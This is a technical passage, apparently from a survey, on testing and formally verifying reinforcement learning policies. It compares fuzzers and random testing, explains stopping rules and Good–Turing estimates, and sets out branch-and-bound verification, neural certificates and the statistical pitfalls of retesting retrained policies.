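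The path search repeats each action to discover its possible outcomes. An outcome with probability 0.1 has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 22 tries. But if the path depends on 20 such outcomes, the chance of seeing all of them, with 22 tries for each, is only about 13%. The search also stops at the goal, so the tests miss dangerous places away from the path.

Pranger and colleagues' loop can end with a proof because its estimates also cover untested states. A search for failures has no such estimates, so its results can't show that every failure has been found. Nearly all searches therefore stop when a set budget runs out. STARLA stops when it reaches its targets or after ten generations, whichever comes first. CureFuzz, a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar situations, stops after 12 hours (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*).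 Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, argues that no testing method can guarantee finding every violation, and therefore adds a monitor to check the policy in operation.

### Why a clean search differs from a clean sample

The zero-failure bound applies to independent runs that all have the same probability of failing. A guided search meets neither condition, because it chooses tests for their chance of failing and bases each choice on earlier results.

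An experiment in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) shows how misleading the zero-failure bound can be. The policy they tested was for Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and it failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests. They then ran 20 campaigns with G-Model, a search that uses a generative model to create test situations, and 19 of them found no failure in 100,000 tests. For one of these 19 campaigns, the bound would give a failure probability of at most 0.003% with 95% confidence, but the rate in random tests was 0.056%, almost 19 times as high. G-Model tends to test starting situations near the edges of the range, and the failures were near the middle.

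A well-aimed search that finds no failures can also be stronger evidence than the same number of random runs. How strong depends on the search's power, the probability that it would have found a failure if the policy had failures of the kind in question. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a policy has such failures. If a search with 95% power finds none, that chance falls to about 5%. If the power is 5%, roughly what G-Model achieved on Mountain Car, it falls only to 49%.

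Testers can estimate a search's power by running it on policies with known failures. Lin and colleagues did this for their own method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), which spreads tests evenly but starts with the situations that a person would expect to be hardest. On a simulated walking robot that failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, all 20 PRT campaigns found a failure within 1,461 tests. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the power at that budget is at least 86%, because a search with 86% power would succeed in all 20 campaigns about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The estimate also applies only to that policy, since another policy might have rarer failures or have them in places that a person would not expect.

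### Do the rankings depend on the budget?

Mazouni and colleagues compared MDPFuzz, a version without its coverage component, and random testing on seven tasks. Each method had 5,000 tests, including those that filled the pool, and every campaign was repeated five times, or three for the driving simulator CARLA. The version without coverage found at least as many failures as the full version on every task, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. On Lunar Lander, where the policy failed in about 0.5% of cases, both versions only matched random testing, even though the failures were clustered.

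The coverage component is a further disadvantage under a time limit. Calculating coverage more than doubled the total time on every task except CARLA, so the full version of MDPFuzz, which includes this component, completes far fewer tests in 12 hours.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers and random testing on three tasks, with 12 hours per campaign and five repetitions. One of the tasks, BipedalWalker, involves a two-legged robot on rough ground. They used a version of MDPFuzz updated to reflect the replication's findings. To exclude impossible situations, they counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded in the same situation.

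| Method | Crashes, Mountain Car | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Crashes per 100 tests, BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 3.3 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 1.8 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 5.6 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 1.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 1.1 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 1.3 |

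MDPFuzz led throughout the 12 hours, so a shorter time limit would not have changed the winner, but comparing the methods after an equal number of tests could have. On BipedalWalker, the quality-diversity search, which looks for failures that differ from one another, found the most crashes per test but completed only about a third as many tests as MDPFuzz. The quality-diversity search would suit a physical robot better, because running each test takes so long that the time spent choosing it hardly matters.

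Rankings also depend on the version of each program. In experiments by He and colleagues, CureFuzz found 658 crashes on BipedalWalker in 12 hours and MDPFuzz found 126. Kang and colleagues found almost 12 times as many crashes with MDPFuzz as with CureFuzz. Their updated version of MDPFuzz probably explains much of the reversal.

The number of tests before the first failure is more informative than the total number of crashes when judging a search that found no failures. Lin and colleagues measured this number, averaged over 20 campaigns, for four policies that each failed in fewer than 0.25% of random tests.

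| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

MDPFuzz was no faster than random testing on three of the four tasks. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward, so a fuzzer can't use the reward to tell which successes were close to failure. In Mountain Car, low-reward successes surround the failures, so searching near them leads to failures. But the 96 tests counted for MDPFuzz there apparently exclude the 2,000 successful tests it received as a starting pool, so its real advantage over random testing was much smaller than that count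 implies.

PRT had the lowest average on every task except Mountain Car, where the failures were some distance from where its designers had expected them. On the walking robot, PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

A program can therefore produce thousands of crashes from a policy that fails fairly often and still be slow to find the first failure of a better one. Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting situations from which the different programs reached crashes, so one search finding no failures is weak evidence that another would find none.

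Using more than one search method is especially important after retraining. When Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on crashes from the quality-diversity search, the same search found 42% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15% more than before and MDPFuzz found 31% more. A developer who repeated only the original search would have thought the policy had become safer.

### Stopping when discoveries become rare

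A tester can stop when the search hardly finds anything new, rather than when a fixed budget runs out. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping a software fuzzer when it reaches fewer than 10 new program branches in 15 minutes. A tester can apply the same idea to new failures, or to the measures that guide an evolutionary search. Such rules save time when a search has stalled, but they don't show why it stalled.

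In Kang and colleagues' comparison, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of situations to explore after about four hours on Mountain Car and eight on BipedalWalker, while MDPFuzz kept finding crashes. In every repetition on BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes, the same as the number of starting situations it received. It had probably used them up, and the policy still had many more failures.

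Coverage has a similar weakness. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer cannot find faults in code it cannot reach. Coverage may therefore stop growing because the fuzzer has already covered all the code it can reach. For a policy, coverage also depends on how the tester divides the states into cells. CureFuzz covered 8% of the cells when He and colleagues divided each dimension of the CARLA states into five parts, and 3.4% when they used ten. Even full coverage would not rule out failures, because a policy can succeed in one state of a cell and fail in another.

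*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) calculates in advance how many purely random software tests are enough for coverage to stop growing noticeably. The calculation requires only the number of statements or branches in the program, but it doesn't apply to fuzzing or evolutionary search, which use feedback from earlier tests.

### Estimating the chance of something new

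Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, invented a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred before, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test as an animal caught in a survey. The Good–Turing estimate is:

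chance that the next test shows a new kind of behaviour ≈ n₁ / N

A tester can estimate the chance that the next test shows something new as n₁/N, where N is the number of tests and n₁ is the number of kinds of result that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 random runs of a robot into seven kinds, which occurred 700, 250, 40, 6, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two kinds appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next run shows something new is 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

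The formula works because the order of independent runs doesn't matter, so any of the 1,000 runs could have come last. A run that is the only one of its kind would then have been a discovery, and the other runs would not. The share of such runs therefore estimates how often a run at this stage reveals something new. In symbols, if kind i has probability p_i:

expected value of n₁ / N = sum over i of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N − 1)

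The right-hand side is exactly the probability that a run shows a new kind after N − 1 earlier runs.

If no run has failed and every failure would count as a new kind, the chance of a failure is at most the chance of seeing a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate is then an approximate upper limit on the failure probability. Barakat's *Towards the absence of bugs* quotes Böhme on this use. But the estimate has no confidence level. After 1,000 clean runs, it would be 0 if every kind had appeared at least twice, while the zero-failure bound would still be 0.3% at 95% confidence. Good–Turing is more useful when a tester has already found some failures and wants to know how likely the next run is to reveal a different kind.

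The estimate also depends on counting whole runs. If the tester counts individual states instead, one run through 50 states that no other run visited adds 50 to n₁, although it is only one discovery. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem in software, where parts of a program that always run together make the estimate far too high.

### Why adaptive search biases the estimate

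In a guided search, the order of the tests does matter, because each result affects which tests are run next. Suppose a robot reaches a narrow doorway in one of every 1,000 random runs and falls in 1% of those. A random run then ends in a fall with probability 1 in 100,000. Once a fuzzer has reached the doorway and starts half of its later tests near it, the probability rises to 1 in 200. An estimate from the earlier tests could not have predicted this increase. The fuzzer also soon repeats any unusual behaviour it finds, which lowers n₁ and makes the search look more complete than it is.

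*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that correct for it. In Böhme's earlier experiments, which ran a software fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the uncorrected estimates became more accurate as tests accumulated. Policy testers rarely have that much data. In CARLA, Kang and colleagues completed only about 2,400 random tests in 12 hours, so the smallest nonzero Good–Turing estimate would have been about 0.04%.

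A newer proposal is to stop when at least as many kinds have been seen twice as have been seen once. In the robot example, one kind appeared twice and two appeared once, so testing would continue. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) leaves verifying this rule to future work. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine the hypothesis behind it, that adaptive bias is smallest when the two numbers are equal.

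Even a correct estimate would apply only to the search that produced it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker finds a fault the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. A robot in everyday use faces situations from a different distribution than the search did, so its failure rate can be higher or lower than the estimate.

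### Why search for failures at all?

A guided search needs only a way to run the policy and recognise a failure, not a model of the environment's probabilities, so it can test policies in simulators such as CARLA, which have too many states to list. Tappler and colleagues needed a few minutes for their path search and a few hours for fuzzing on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

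Guided searches can also find failures that a small random test would probably miss. On Lunar Lander, PRT needed 70 tests on average to find the first failure, while 70 random tests of the same policy would have had about an 89% chance of finding none. A reproducible failure in a realistic situation is useful however the tester found it, because developers can study it, add it to the training data, or use it to train a warning system. Kang and colleagues trained warning systems on crashes from one fuzzer, and these systems usually recognised crashes from the other fuzzers with more than 95% accuracy.

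A tester who also needs a failure rate can reserve part of the budget for independent runs sampled from the situations expected in use. If the policy stays the same and the tester fixes the number of these runs in advance, the zero-failure bound applies to them regardless of what the guided search found.

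## When does a loop of counterexamples and refinement end?

A verifier can check whole regions of states at once, whereas a guided search tries one situation at a time. The verifier can therefore prove that a policy has no failures even when the states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. It starts with large regions and refines those it can't settle, until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. For some networks, this process is guaranteed to reach a proof or a counterexample given enough time, but loops that also retrain the policy usually have no such guarantee.

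### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound calculates a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over a region. If the bounds are enough to determine whether the property holds there, the region is finished. Otherwise, it splits the region and does the same for each part.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can be up to 1 metre to either side of the centre line. Its policy brakes whenever the score for braking exceeds the score for accelerating. At position x, the difference between the scores is

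margin = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. To prove that the robot always brakes, the program has to show that the margin is always positive.

1. Over the whole region, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This leaves the question open.
2. The program splits the region at x = 0. In the right half, ReLU(−x) is 0, so the margin lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The left half gives the same result.
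3. Both halves have passed, so the program stops with a proof.

The bound in step 1 was too low because it allowed both terms to be 1 at once, which cannot happen at any position. If the constant in the formula were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the program could try x = 1, find a margin of −0.1 and stop with a counterexample.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such a run as a proof tree. Each split creates branches, and proving every branch safe proves the original region safe. The verifier can justify each finished branch with a few inequalities. In the right half of the corridor, for example, a violation would require x ≥ 1.5, which contradicts x ≤ 1. A much simpler program can check this step without relying on the verifier.

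### When branch-and-bound must end

For a ReLU network, the program can split on neurons instead of positions. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once the program has fixed which one every neuron does, the network is a linear function, and linear programming gives an exact answer. With n neurons there are at most 2^n cases, so the process must end. A verifier is called complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Marzari and colleagues note that several tools are complete only if they branch exhaustively or use linear programming.

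Checking every case is infeasible even for small networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 186 standard tasks for networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each network has 300 neurons, so the worst case is 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice, the bounds settle many cases early. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some tasks never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per task.

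Splitting only the inputs can also create a huge number of regions. The aircraft networks have five inputs, so dividing each into 100 parts gives 10 billion regions. The splitting may even go on forever. For example, ReLU(x) − x equals 0 for every x between 0 and 1, but a program that uses simple interval bounds can't prove that it is never negative by splitting the inputs. On a region from a to b, the bounds give a − b as the lowest value, which is negative however narrow the region is. Splitting on the neuron solves the problem at once, because the function becomes x − x, which is 0.

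A timeout therefore reflects how hard the calculation is, not whether the network is safe. Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, contains networks rewritten to be harder to verify while behaving exactly as before. A verifier could prove the original network safe and time out on the rewritten one, although the two are equally safe.

A result's label can also mislead. Most verifiers return "unsat" when they have proved that no counterexample exists, but SobolBox, a tool included in Kaulen and colleagues' report, returns it after sampling inputs and searching near the extreme values. Its developer describes this result as high-confidence but unsound.

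### Refining a coarse model of a random policy

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) calculate a limit on the risk over a whole run, which a proof about single decisions doesn't provide. They do this for policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Their program groups states into regions and calculates the lowest and highest probability with which the policy takes each action in each region. If the two probabilities for any action differ by more than a threshold φ, the program splits the region.

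To save time, the program first samples 1,000 states from the region. If their probabilities already differ too much, it splits the region without calculating the exact range. It also uses the samples to choose a cut that separates states in which the policy behaves differently. The result is a finite model with ranges instead of exact probabilities. The program then calculates from this model an upper bound on the probability of failure within a set number of steps.

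Bacci and Parker tested a policy that keeps a car from hitting the one in front. The table shows some of their results for seven steps.

| Shape of the regions | φ | Upper bound on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 |

A smaller φ gave a better bound but took almost three times as long. Unlike the ε of the convergence rule, φ doesn't limit the error in the final result. With φ = 0.33, the bounds for this policy ranged from 0.031 to 0.47, depending on the shapes and on whether the program merged regions that lay inside earlier ones.

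The method gives no lower bound on the failure probability, so it can't prove a policy unsafe, and a high upper bound isn't evidence of danger. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing, one setting with rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63, but using octagons proved that the policy never failed within the 20 steps. Bacci and Parker set a three-hour limit, and some finer settings for a pendulum task timed out.

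### How a certificate covers runs of any length

A certificate, which gives every state a number, can show that a policy reaches its target and can also put an upper limit on the probability that the policy fails on the way. Certificates are especially useful when there is no step limit. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) points out that a violation may then show up only in an infinite run.

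Suppose a policy has to reach a target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a certificate V that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its average value after the next step is lower by at least some fixed amount.

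V falls on average at each step, like the capital of a gambler who makes unfavourable bets. With ρ = 0.99, V starts at no more than 1 and would have to reach at least 100 before the policy could enter an unsafe state. By Ville's inequality, the probability that V ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. V can't be negative, so its average can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever. Eventually, either the run reaches the target or V reaches 100.

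For example, suppose a robot starts one step from its target and three steps from a cliff. Each move takes it one step towards the target with probability 0.9 and one step towards the cliff with probability 0.1. Let V be 0.2 at the target, 1 at the start, 5 and 25 at the next two positions, and 125 at the cliff. From the start, the average value of V after one move is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68, a fall of 32%. V falls on average by the same proportion from the other two positions. This proves that the probability of reaching the cliff is at most 1/125, or 0.8%. The true probability is about 0.12%.

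If V grew by a factor of 20 per position instead of 5, its average would double with every move, and a verifier would reject it even though the robot's behaviour would be the same. A counterexample in such a loop shows that the certificate is wrong, but the policy may still be safe.

### A learner and a verifier, step by step

Badings and colleagues use a neural network as the certificate and search for it in a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier.

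1. The user supplies a policy from ordinary training.
2. The learner trains the certificate on randomly chosen states and on earlier counterexamples. It also adjusts the policy.
3. The verifier divides the state space into cells and tests a stricter version of each condition, so that a pass covers every state in the cell.
4. If every cell passes, the loop stops with a proof.
5. If a cell fails, the verifier checks whether its centre violates the original condition. If this happens in at least one cell, the verifier sends all the failures to the learner, and the loop returns to step 2.
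6. If it happens in no cell, the verifier splits only the cells that failed and tests the new, smaller ones.

For the condition about the average next value, the stricter version is:

average next value from the centre < lowest value in the cell − τ × K

Here τ is the size of the cell, and K limits how quickly the average next value can change between states. Suppose the average next value is 0.3 below the lowest value in the cell, but τ × K is 0.5. The cell fails only because it is too large, and cells half as wide would probably pass. If V rises on average from the cell's centre, a finer grid won't help, and the learner has to change the certificate or the policy.

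A strict safety objective makes the certificate steep. With ρ = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, so K is large and the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In their example with ρ = 0.9999, the cells can then be more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, which reduces the number of cells in a two-dimensional grid by a factor of at least 3,600.

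With this change and better estimates of K, the loop proved a success probability of 99.9999% on all four two-dimensional tasks. Average times ranged from 42 seconds to just under three minutes, though one of the 40 runs reached the 30-minute limit. A task typically took 3 to 10 rounds of verification, each lasting about 20 seconds. The number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. With 100 divisions per dimension, there are 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. On a four-dimensional task, the loop proved 99.99% within 90 minutes for only five of ten random starts.

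Nothing guarantees that the next certificate will be better than the last. The learner stores a limited number of counterexamples and replaces some at random, so it may repeat an old mistake.

### How often these loops finish

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose certificates for 105 systems with known equations of motion. The certificates and any policies were formulas rather than trained networks. Automatic solvers checked most of the conditions. If they reached no clear answer within 30 seconds, a language model tried to write a proof that the proof checker Lean would accept. The program used counterexamples and failed proofs to request a better certificate. It allowed at most five certificates and 40 minutes per system.

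The loop verified 81 systems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback. For the 24 systems it did not verify, the loop found neither a valid certificate nor a proof that none exists, so they may still be safe. Among the 81 successes, 13 conditions had timed out in the solvers before Lean accepted a proof. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition increased the number of certificates they could verify alone only from 58 to 59 of the 81.

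Results also depend on who chooses the problems. In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) tested their tool on 17 problems with ten random starts each. It succeeded every time on 12 of them and in 70% to 90% of runs on each of the other five. Cao and colleagues ran the same tool on 49 of their systems, and it verified eight, only five of them under the exact conditions. Their own method verified 38.

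Edwards and colleagues state that their loop may never terminate, so they stop it after 25 or 100 rounds, depending on the property, and count an unfinished run as a failure. The random start can make a large difference. On one problem, successful runs took between 1.3 and 312 seconds. It therefore makes sense to try several starts, since a proof found on the tenth attempt is as valid as one found on the first.

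*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied a sound and complete verifier to a policy that docks a spacecraft. If this verifier finds no counterexample, it has proved the certificate for the model. The five tasks had starting positions up to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres from the target in each direction. The loop had five attempts of 12 hours at each task. With standard certificates, one of the 25 attempts succeeded. Setting the certificate's value in advance for target and unsafe states made training easier, and the loop then succeeded for distances of up to 3 metres.

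All attempts at 4 and 5 metres timed out, although the task was possible. Mandal and colleagues then built the solution in stages. They verified a policy for a small region around the target, then trained another to steer the spacecraft into that region from further away, and so on. With five stages, they covered distances up to 11 metres in about 5.7 hours.

The spacecraft model has no randomness, so adding stages doesn't weaken the guarantee. With random disturbances, the stages' failure probabilities add up. If each of five stages succeeds with probability at least 99%, the whole sequence is guaranteed to succeed with probability at least about 95%. Žikelić and colleagues therefore derived a stronger guarantee from each stage's certificate.

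### What remains valid after a repair

Badings et al. and Mandal et al. let the learner change the policy along with the certificate, so the final proof applies only to the last version of the policy, not to the one the user supplied. To check the original policy, the user has to keep it fixed and train only the certificate.

Any repair raises the same problem, because earlier queries and runs were about the old policy. Some of that work may still be reusable, because only one of the three conditions on V, the one about the average next value, involves the policy. After a small repair, the tester can recheck that condition with the old certificate before searching for a new one.

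The optimistic and pessimistic estimates depend only on the model and the decisions the tester has seen, which can also shorten the retesting of a repaired policy. On the slippery floor, the tester could repeat the same 33 queries on the repaired policy. If the answers were the same, all the old verdicts would still hold, even if the policy acted differently elsewhere. Where an answer had changed, the tester would have to restore the deleted actions, delete the ones the repaired policy did not choose, and recalculate.

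Developers can't take the same shortcut with old runs. If they trained the repaired policy on the situations in which its predecessor failed, it may pass them for that reason alone.

### When repeated testing lets an unsafe version pass

Repeating a test until something passes is as misleading for retrained policies as it was for the reactor software. Suppose a policy must fail in less than 1% of runs, and a version passes if 299 new runs are all clean. A version that fails in exactly 1% of runs then has almost a 5% chance of passing. The developers retrain after every failed test and stop at the first pass. If they test ten such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is

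1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If the first 20 versions are unsafe, the loop has a 64% chance of stopping at one of them. With 50 unsafe versions, the chance is 92%. If the first nine are unsafe and the tenth is safe, the loop has a 37% chance of stopping before it reaches the safe one.

One remedy is to divide the allowed 5% error among the tests of each version. If the developers plan at most ten versions, each test can have an error of 0.5%, which requires 528 clean runs instead of 299. If they don't know how many versions they will need, they can allow the test of version i an error of 5% divided by i × (i + 1), as with rounds of sampling.

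| Version | Allowed error | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 477 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 766 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,216 |

The hundredth version needs only about three times as many runs as the first. Bad versions usually take far fewer, because the tester can reject them at the first failure. For instance, a policy that fails in 5% of runs first fails after 20 runs on average.

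The other remedy is to reserve a test set that nobody uses during development. The developers can use any other tests to find faults and choose a version, then test the chosen version once on the reserved set. With 299 reserved runs, the chance of error is still 5%, however many versions came before. If the policy fails and the developers repair it, they need a new reserved set, and the next final test counts as a second attempt. New runs take little effort in a simulator, but on a physical robot the developers may be able to run only one or two such tests.

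A sound verifier doesn't need either remedy, since it never accepts an invalid certificate. A verifier with a bug is more dangerous in a loop than in a single check, because the loop keeps proposing certificates until the verifier accepts one. The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a benchmark for finding such bugs. Every task in it has counterexamples, some deliberately hard to find, so a verifier that reports a proof on any task is almost certainly faulty. Cao and colleagues reduce this risk for the conditions they prove in Lean, because a small, separate program checks every step of those proofs.
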